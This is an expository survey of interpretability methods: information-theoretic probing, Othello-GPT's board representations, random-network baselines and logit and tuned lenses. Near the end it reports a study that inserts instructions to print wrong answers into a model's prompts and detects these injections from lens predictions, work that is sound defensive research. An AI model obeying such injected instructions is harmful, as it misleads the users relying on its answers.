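English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. FastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT improved on fastText in five of eleven languages, by at most 0.27 bits (in Korean). For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT improved on fastText in all eleven, by between 0.05 bits (in Turkish) and 0.55 bits (in English). The English gain is 12% of the labels' total entropy and about 16% of the 3.48 bits that fastText provides, but the paper incorrectly describes it as 12% more information than fastText provides.

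In the other six languages the part-of-speech gain was zero or negative, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish. A true gain cannot be negative, since anyone with the activation can work out the word and look up its vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that with limited training data, the probes on BERT fell further short of the true probabilities than the probes on fastText did. So even these experiments measured how well a probe could learn from a given number of examples. They concede that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and ask other researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously.

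### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had offered a definition two months earlier, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They give the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

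Their definition fixes what the reader can do. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of allowed prediction functions, such as all linear probes, including ones that ignore their input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any function in the set can reach, and V-information is how much the activation lowers it:

$$\mathbb{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid H) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[H](Z)\big]$$

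$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H\to Z) = \mathbb{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid\varnothing) - \mathbb{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid H)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If it doesn't, the data-processing inequality can fail. Suppose an activation holds two random bits, $a$ and $b$, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The best linear probe can only guess, so the V-information is zero. If the next layer also computes the product $ab$, a linear probe can use $a+b-2ab$, which equals the label. The V-information then rises to one bit, although the mutual information is one bit at both layers.

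In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this theory to reply to Pimentel and colleagues that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". A unique serial number for every sentence would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does. In their view, choosing $\mathcal{V}$ means stating a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. The right probe size then depends on the hypothesis, and the transformer architecture makes a linear one the natural default.

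They also changed how probes use a baseline. Suppose a layer keeps only what is needed to tag ambiguous words like "walk" and discards the rest. A probe on that layer would do worse than one on plain word vectors, and subtracting the two scores would suggest that the layer contributes nothing. Conditional probing gives the second probe both inputs, the baseline $B$ and the activation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H\to Z\mid B) = \mathbb{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid B) - \mathbb{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid B,H).$$

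They applied this to the comparison of ELMo's two layers. On fine-grained part-of-speech tags, simple subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. Conditioning on the word vectors gave 0.21 and 0.20. Selectivity, which also corrects for word identity, had put the second layer clearly ahead, but conditioning only narrowed the first layer's lead. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but most of what faded was already available from the word vectors.

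V-information can also be measured without a trained probe. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) instead uses the language model's own output head and measures, at selected layers, how much including the question reduces the head's uncertainty about the answer. Like the logit lens, this method can't learn the task from labels, but it may miss information stored in a form the head can't decode.

### Baselines for published probes of Llama 2

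Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds on conditional probing by placing each score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict, which is the limit set by the data-processing inequality. Garg reports how much of the distance between them a probe covers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

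$R^2$ is the share of variance that a predictor explains. For published probes of Llama 2, a predecessor of Llama 3.1, Garg set the ceiling at 1 and used text-only baselines built from short sequences of characters or words.

Some claims held up well, including the one about places around the world. A baseline that predicts their coordinates from character sequences in their names reaches an $R^2$ of 0.61, but the published probes close 63% to 77% of the gap between that and a perfect score of 1. For places in New York City, the baseline reaches 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter one. The New York scores are no evidence of a map of the city, since the names often contain boroughs and numbers.

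Probes for a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a text classifier reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model represents them.

In a second experiment, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on noisier data. The conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but this isn't evidence of a worse representation, because the ceiling (the gain available) also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The probe recovered about 95% of the available gain in both cases.

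### Paying for labels by the bit

V-information does not depend on how many examples a probe needs. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that takes this into account. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits she must send to give Bob the labels.

In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. With $K$ possible labels, the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Both of them then train identical probes on everything sent so far and use those probes to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, so the total is

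$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 q_{\theta_i}\big(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Take eight words labelled noun or verb, sent in blocks of two, two and four. Suppose each activation is just a sign, alternating between plus and minus, and that the probe estimates a label's probability by counting earlier examples with the same sign:

$$q = \frac{\text{earlier examples with this sign and this label} + 1}{\text{earlier examples with this sign} + 2}$$

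The real labels are noun for every plus and verb for every minus. The random labels are noun, verb, verb, noun, noun, noun, verb, verb.

| Block | Real: probability of each correct label | Real: bits | Random: probability of each correct label | Random: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two labels) | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| 2 (two labels) | 2/3 | 1.17 | 1/3 | 3.17 |
| 3 (four labels) | 3/4 | 1.66 | 1/2 | 4.00 |
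| Total | | 4.83 | | 9.17 |

Sending eight labels without a probe would take eight bits. The real labels take fewer because the probe learns the rule early. The random labels take more because training on the first block leads the probe to predict later labels wrongly.

In a control task, each word keeps its random tag, so the code does get shorter as words recur. Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then random tags:

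| Source of the activations | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| ELMo, second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags take 1.7 times as many bits. The two scores seem to measure different things, though Voita and Titov treat the accuracy as simply wrong. A word vector identifies the word, which determines its random tag but not always its real one. Once trained, the probe can therefore predict the random tags more accurately, but it needs more examples to learn them.

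The variational code counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights plus the bits needed to encode the labels given those weights, and training prunes units that add more bits than they save. On the word vectors, the probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for real tags, and 214 and 137 for random tags. Code length was much less sensitive than accuracy to the probe's design. In eight of ten settings, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for random tags, but the code was shorter for real tags in all ten.

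Description length also separates trained networks from random ones, which mutual information cannot do. In another part-of-speech experiment, probes got 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online code took 192 kilobits for the trained version and 294 for the random one.

Researchers using this method still have to choose a probe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online code depends on the learning algorithm and has no explicit penalty for model size. A large probe can therefore get a short code if it learns quickly.

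A result counted in bits still needs a control. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, proposes that a selective probe should not compress random labels at all. That is too strict when each word always gets the same random tag. The labels in the ELMo experiment would take over 5,000 kilobits without a probe, so even the random ones were compressed at least sevenfold.

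*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses the bit count of a probe's parameters in a different argument. Parameters that can store only $P$ bits cannot reproduce $N$ random yes-or-no labels if $N$ is much larger than $P$, so the paper infers that high training accuracy on enough examples must reflect knowledge in the language model. This inference works for random labels, but real labels may follow a rule short enough to fit in $P$ bits, which the probe could learn itself.

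### Do the two controls select the same probe?

Control tasks randomize the labels, while control functions remove information from the activation. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that researchers would pick much the same probes with either. They measure both controls by loss instead of accuracy. For the control task, the extra loss on random labels is

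$$\text{loss}_{\text{control}} - \text{loss}_{\text{real}} = I(H;Z) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} + \text{constant},$$

where each KL term is the probe's shortfall on that task. The control function gives an equation of the same form if it replaces activations with random vectors. If the probe falls equally short on the real and control tasks, both differences track the mutual information.

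The derivation treats the control labels as independent of the activation, which isn't true when each word has a fixed tag and the activation identifies the word. The equation still holds if every representation preserves word identity, because each then carries the same information about the random tag. The KL terms are a larger problem. A small probe falls far short on random tags because it cannot memorize them. Selectivity is meant to reward this shortfall, but Zhu and Rudzicz treat it as an error.

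Their experiments also support the claim only weakly. They trained probes on multilingual BERT in more than 10,000 configurations and ranked them by selectivity and by information gain. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single control correlate about as weakly, between 0.06 and 0.18. Correlations this low suggest that the two controls would often select different probes, although Belinkov repeats the conclusion that they are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

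### Which claims the measures support

Mutual information indicates whether a label can be recovered from an activation at all. For decoder-only transformers, the injectivity theorem largely settles this before anyone trains a probe, because anything the text determines can in principle be recovered from the last activation. V-information and description length indicate how easily the label can be recovered. V-information restricts the probe to a set of allowed functions, while description length depends on how many examples or how large a probe is needed. Conditional probing tests whether the activation makes something easy to recover that isn't easy to recover from the baseline.

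None of these measures shows that the network uses the information. Description length may be related to use, since Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to rely on properties with shorter description lengths. But that is a correlation across properties, and an auditor would still need an intervention to test whether the network uses a particular property.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) argues that a probe can at least prove that a model is not using information. If a linear probe's prediction has more mutual information with the right answer than the model's own output does, the activation contains something that didn't reach the output. The inequality is sound, but how much it matters depends on the probe. The text of a solvable math problem determines the answer, and because the map from text to activations is injective, the activation determines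 it too. A powerful enough probe could therefore outperform the model by solving the problem itself.

Even a linear probe needs a fair baseline. In a model that generates human motion, a linear probe on the last layer predicted how balanced the final movement would be better than a calculation from the model's own current estimate of that movement. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out that the estimate might hold the same information in a less convenient form. The layer's information counts as hidden knowledge only if a probe on the layer predicts balance better than an equally flexible probe on the estimate, or adds to what that probe can predict.

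## Othello-GPT's board and the test on untrained networks

Researchers can also compare a probe with a random-network baseline, which applies the same method, labels and training data to a network of the same design with random weights. The untrained versions of ELMo and GPT-2 in the earlier experiments were baselines of this kind, and probes tagged parts of speech almost as well on the untrained ELMo as on the trained one.

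### What an untrained network keeps

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, examined why untrained networks do so well. They trained recurrent networks on four tasks, including language modeling and translation into German, to find out which teaches the most grammar. For comparison, they included untrained networks with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1.

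Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted two sets of tags. One was the usual 45 parts of speech. The other was a set of 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with its neighbors and nearly determine the structure of the sentence. They trained each probe on all the labelled sentences, then on 10% and on 1% of them. The table gives percentage accuracy at the best recurrent layer, next to a simple lookup that gives each word its most frequent tag:

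| Tags | Share of probe data | Lookup | Untrained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, training the network seems to add only 3.1 points for parts of speech. With 1% of the data, it adds 20.3 points, and the untrained network does worse than the lookup.

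Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on untrained networks were memorizing phrases. A random recurrent network mixes the vectors for a word and its neighbors, but different phrases still give different activations. With enough examples, a probe can learn that the activation for "walk" after "the" goes with a noun, but with few examples, most of the test phrases are missing from its training data. To check this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the activation, out of about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes on the untrained networks were more accurate than probes on any trained network, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging does not come from preserving more information about which words appeared.

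Engineers had used the same property for years in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network's weights random and train only a readout.

As with ELMo, probes on translation networks tag parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second. The untrained networks show the same pattern, with accuracies of 93.8% and 90.3% in that order, so the architecture could explain it.

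Training a network can even lower a probe's score. With all the probe data, networks trained to reproduce their input reached at most 93.1% on parts of speech, slightly below the untrained ones. With 1% of the data, they did better than the untrained ones, so they had learned something that didn't show up in the full-data comparison. A gap between trained and untrained networks therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how many labels the probe had.

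### A board hidden in a list of moves

A probe is less able to look up a label that depends on a long calculation. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses such a label, the current state of the board in a game of Othello. Two players take turns putting black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so working out the current board from a list of moves requires replaying the game.

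Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and its training data contain only lists of moves. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorization doesn't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

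They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These are the error rates, in percent, at each network's best layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

In the part-of-speech experiments, a hidden layer mostly helped the probe memorize. Here it reduces error by only 1.3 points on the untrained network but by 18.7 points on the network trained on random games. The untrained network's activations also carry a scrambled record of the moves, but the larger probe could not work out the board from that record, so on the trained network it must have used something the network had computed. The probe might still have finished a calculation that the network had only begun, so the result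 doesn't show how much of the calculation the network had done.

The linear probes were only 6.3 points more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Next they tested whether the network uses what the larger probe reads. To flip one disc, they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation $x$ by gradient descent until the probe $p$ reported the desired board $B'$:

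$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. After an edit to a single layer, the next layer could partly restore the original disc from the unedited positions, so the researchers edited every layer from the fourth onward. They then compared the new board's $N$ legal moves with the network's top $N$ predictions and counted every missing or extra move as an error.

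Over 1,000 positions, the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 other positions, which no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board information the probe reads, because the probe had learned only to report discs, so the network's own later layers had to work out which moves the altered board allowed.

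### Mine and theirs

The result left open whether the network itself represented the board linearly. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was calculating the board from something linear underneath. Martin Wattenberg, a member of the original team, thought the network's own representation was nonlinear. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post by Nanda, describes the disagreement and settled it in Olah's favor.

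The clue was a single MLP unit that responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when those colors were reversed. Black normally plays the odd moves and white the even ones, and Othello-GPT predicts moves for both. So on every move, the unit responds when the player to move owns E2 and the opponent owns D1.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. With the old labels, linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy and probes with a hidden layer 98.7%. With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6%.

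A small example shows why the old labels defeated a linear probe. For an occupied square, let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's color is then the product $mt$, where +1 means black:

| Turn | $t$ | Owner of the disc | $m$ | Color, $mt$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | Player to move | +1 | Black (+1) |
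| Black | +1 | Opponent | −1 | White (−1) |
| White | −1 | Player to move | +1 | White (−1) |
| White | −1 | Opponent | −1 | Black (+1) |

Suppose the activation stores $m$ and $t$ along two separate directions. A linear probe computes $am + bt + k$ and answers "black" if the result is positive. The two black cases require

$$a+b+k>0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a-b+k>0,$$

which add up to $k>0$. The two white cases require

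$$-a+b+k<0 \quad\text{and}\quad a-b+k<0,$$

which add up to $k<0$. No weights satisfy all four. And if both players' turns are equally common, a positive $m$ goes with black as often as with white, so training has no reason to give it any weight.

One hidden layer with two ReLU units is enough to solve the problem, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t)$$

equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspects that the larger probe learned something of this sort. It had found real information, but it did the last step of the calculation itself.

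The example also accounts for the linear probes' scores. A square is empty until someone plays there, which is easy to read from the moves. A probe that identified all the empty squares and guessed the color of the rest would be right about 53% + 23.5% = 76.5% of the time. The linear probes scored 75.0% in one study and 79.6% in the other.

The linear probe failed because it was given the wrong labels. A bigger probe could compensate for them, which hid the mistake. A researcher who sees a linear probe fail could add a hidden layer or ask for a different property, and these lead to different accounts of what the network stores, so capacity and labels have to be judged together. Adjusting the probe doesn't show which labels to try. Nanda found the right ones by looking at individual units.

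The better labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the model's representation of the board without gradient descent, by adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream. This left an average of 0.10 errors after flipping a disc and 0.02 after erasing one, compared with 0.12 and 0.11 for the older method.

### Later checks on the Othello result

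The accuracies of 34% to 37% that Nanda and colleagues list in the follow-up for a linear probe on a randomized network should not serve as a baseline. Always answering "empty" would get about half the squares right, so a properly trained probe should not score as low as 34%. But the error rates that Li and colleagues report correspond to accuracies between 71% and 73%.

Garg uses a more demanding baseline, a predictor that tracks which player put a disc on each square, and how long ago, but never flips any discs. With black and white labels, it gets 80% of squares right and the linear probe gets 74%, so disc placement alone could explain the probe's score. With "mine" and "theirs" labels, the baseline gets 81% and the probe gets 99%. Adding the activations to the placement features improves a linear predictor by 18 percentage points with "mine" and "theirs" labels, but doesn't improve it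 with black and white labels.

The floor is also higher than the roughly 75% that the best probe reached on an untrained network, even though Garg used positions with fewer empty squares, which makes the task harder. An untrained network's activations contain the moves in scrambled form, whereas someone building a floor can choose the most useful facts about the moves. Beating the result from a random network therefore doesn't show that a probe would beat a good predictor that sees only the input.

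Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object to probes altogether, arguing that they pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges the board as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello and fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's. The models' representations aligned closely, with up to 99% accuracy even when the maps were fitted without matched pairs of positions. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the probes gave.

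It is good evidence that different models organize the game alike. But the map between models is also fitted, and models trained on the same games might have learned similarly which squares tend to follow one another without tracking flips. Garg's comparison tests flip tracking directly.

The relabelling also works on other networks. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers trained on variants of the game with different rules, including some trained on several variants at once. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" for every variant, though less accurately in early layers and in networks trained on several variants.

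### An explanation as an estimate

Comparing a trained network with one random copy leaves open how much random copies differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test. Apply the method to $B$ random networks and record the score $T_b$ for each. If the trained network scores $T_{\text{obs}}$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, $\hat p = 1/101$, or about 0.0099. Even with 20 random networks, it can fall below 0.05. Because of the added 1s, a network that was itself random would get a value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Strictly speaking, up to one in twenty dead salmons could therefore still pass a test against fully random networks at that threshold, although the paper says none can remain.

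The paper applies the test to three linear probes, using 100 random networks for each. The probe for sentiment in film reviews predicted it much better than chance from every layer of BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. For the coordinates of places around the world, the later layers of a small Pythia model were clearly better than the random networks.

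A random network's scrambled record of the words is often enough to tell praise from complaint, so a trained network can do little better on this task. The sentiment result therefore doesn't prove that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

The test is part of a broader proposal to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state which questions $q$ the explanation must answer, which explanations $e$ are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer, $D$. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error:

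$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

Researchers would then report the remaining error, the uncertainty of the estimate and the result of a test against random networks. For circuits and other causal explanations, they would also ask what happens when someone changes an activation.

Comparison with untrained networks cannot help choose between two explanations that fit equally well, which the paper treats as the deeper problem. In Othello-GPT, for example, a nonlinear code for black and white and a linear code for "mine" and "theirs" both predict the board almost perfectly, far better than anything available from an untrained network. Even edits that flip discs barely separate them, with 0.12 and 0.10 errors respectively. The main reasons to prefer the linear account are that it is simpler and makes sense of individual units.

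### Ways to randomize a network

"Random network" can mean several things, and each rules out a different explanation of a high score:

| Comparison network | What it keeps | What a better score on the trained network rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh weights throughout | The design, and a scrambled record of the input | The probe needed nothing the network had learned |
| Trained token vectors, random layers | Also whatever training stored about each token | The token vectors alone, passed through random layers, explain the score |
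| Trained weights, shuffled within each matrix | The mean and spread of the weights | The scale of the weights explains the score |
| A partly trained copy | Everything learned up to that point | The later training made no difference |

The Pythia test randomized the layers but kept the trained token vectors, or embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45 for the places' coordinates, and the random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. Randomizing the embeddings too would have made the trained layers appear to add geographic information that was already in the embeddings. But 0.38 is still too low a baseline, because random layers damage the information they receive. To find out what the trained layers add, one should also compare them with the embeddings directly.

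Freshly initialized weights can be much smaller or larger than trained ones, which changes how strongly each layer alters the residual stream. A probe might then score higher on the trained network only because the scale of its activations suits the probe better. Shuffling the trained weights guards against this because it preserves their overall sizes while destroying their arrangement, though it does not preserve every property of the activations.

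*The Dead Salmons* also suggests comparing activations with randomly rotated copies of themselves. For a linear probe this is no test at all. If $R$ is the rotation, then

$$w^\top h = (Rw)^\top (Rh),$$

so a probe with rotated weights gives exactly the same answers. The rotation is useful only for methods that read particular coordinates, such as single units.

Methods with nothing to train also need to be tested on untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a training-free search for features in the raw dimensions of language models. Its average scores were between 0.60 and 0.68 on networks with random weights and between 0.76 and 0.84 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold of 0.75, it found none of 175 features in random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 in a random Mistral. The paper attributes the above-chance scores to similarities between token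 vectors that survive random layers. Other researchers have obtained plausible results on random networks from saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and alignment maps.

### When the networks tie, and when the trained one wins

If a probe scores about the same on a trained network as on an untrained one, the measurement has failed, but the network may still have learned something. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports linear probes on a network that designs molecules. For drug-likeness, the probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and the scores differed by no more than 0.036 for any property. Yet only the trained network could design good molecules that chemists could make. The paper concludes that the probes were insensitive to what training had accomplished.

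If a probe does clearly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, training made the information easier to read, but the network may not use it. Whether it does can also vary between layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports editing Othello-GPT's linear representation of the board at one layer at a time. The edits influenced the predicted moves only at certain layers, and the network seemed to develop and use the representation about halfway through its layers.

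Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network's own unembedding matrix gave the right legal moves. From around move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, the reverse of the expected order, and this became more common toward the end of the game. Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the moves as predicted, with 0.112 errors on average. The network probably has a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves, and uses it alongside the board representation.

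## Three lenses on a model's intermediate layers

A lens turns an intermediate activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so a researcher can read a middle layer as a ranked list of tokens. Nanda and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer by which Othello-GPT had computed which moves were legal. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens adds a correction calculated from the model's derivatives.

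### What each lens computes

If $F_k$ is the update that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the activation after the last layer is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k.$$

The model normalizes this vector, which brings it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens does the same to $h_\ell$ and leaves out the sum, as if the remaining layers added nothing. All three lenses fit one formula:

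$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. The lenses differ only in the matrix $M_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$:

| Lens | Matrix $M_\ell$ | Offset $b_\ell$ | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Identity (no change) | 0 | Nothing to find |
| Tuned | $A_\ell$ | Trained | Training against the model's final prediction |
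| Jacobian | $J_\ell$ | 0 | The model's derivatives, averaged |

The tuned lens learns $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ by minimizing the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's own output:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_\ell)\big]$$

The Jacobian lens has no target to match. Its matrix is

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\ t\le t'}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}.$$

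Each entry gives the average change in one number of the final activation when one number of $h_\ell$ rises slightly. The average covers the current position $t$ and every later position $t'$, so the lens scores words the model might say later as well as the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, though in tests ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its main model, the paper takes derivatives only up to the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

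### What the tuned lens gained from training

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. On GPT-2, its readings approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens works much worse on several other models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open language models, the lens's top token is often the token the model has just read, rather than a plausible next one, in more than half of the layers.

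They also found that the logit lens is biased, giving some tokens too much probability on average and others too little. To measure this, they averaged the lens's predictions and the model's final predictions over a large body of text, then took the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, differ by only 0.0068 bits. So if a token's probability rises from layer to layer in the logit lens, it may be because the lens's bias is shrinking.

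Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures, and each trained part of their lens addresses one. First, the updates that the logit lens leaves out do not average to zero, so the model may rely on them as a constant, and the offset $b_\ell$ adds a constant back. Second, the coordinates in which the layers store information shift gradually from layer to layer, and a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the rest. The matrix $A_\ell$ translates one layer's coordinates into those of the last layer.

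"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the perplexity of the tuned lens and the logit lens. Each tuned lens was trained for 250 steps on about 262,000 tokens per step, starting from the logit lens, and then tested on 16.4 million other tokens. A perplexity of 20 means a predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It also did better on BLOOM, where the logit lens had performed poorly.

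The corrections seem to reflect stable properties of the networks. A lens trained on one layer usually works on neighboring layers with a modest loss. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On ordinary text, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's predictions than a lens trained on Vicuna, and on chat data the two did not differ significantly.

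The tuned lens also gave a better measure of how hard an example is. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers Pythia 12B needs before its top answer stops changing, and compared this with how late in training the model settled on that answer. The correlation was higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of eleven tasks. On one task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

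Another application gave a more mixed result. Belrose and colleagues added an instruction to print a wrong answer to some of Pythia 12B's prompts, and tried to detect these attacks from the lens's predictions at each layer. They fitted an outlier detector to the predictions for normal prompts only. As a baseline, they measured how unusual the middle layer's activation was, without using any lens. These are the AUROC scores on four of the nine tasks, with one of the two detectors they tried:

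| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline without a lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO (common sense about time) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The tuned lens did at least as well as the logit lens on all four, and much better on two. But the baseline matched or beat the tuned lens on three of them, and ARC-Challenge was the only one of the nine tasks where the tuned lens clearly won. A perfect score on BoolQ therefore shows that the attack changes the activations greatly, but it is little evidence that the lens's words describe them well.

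### Testing the tuned lens by intervention

Belrose and colleagues chose the model's own output as the training target so that the lens would have no incentive to learn anything the model had not. They then tested whether the lens relies on the same directions in the activations as the model does. For any function $f$ of the activation, they defined the influence of a direction $v$ as

$$\sigma(v;f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big],$$

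where $r(h,v)$ is the activation with its component along $v$ replaced by the average value. They searched for the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. Then they removed each direction during a run of the model and measured the change in its real output.

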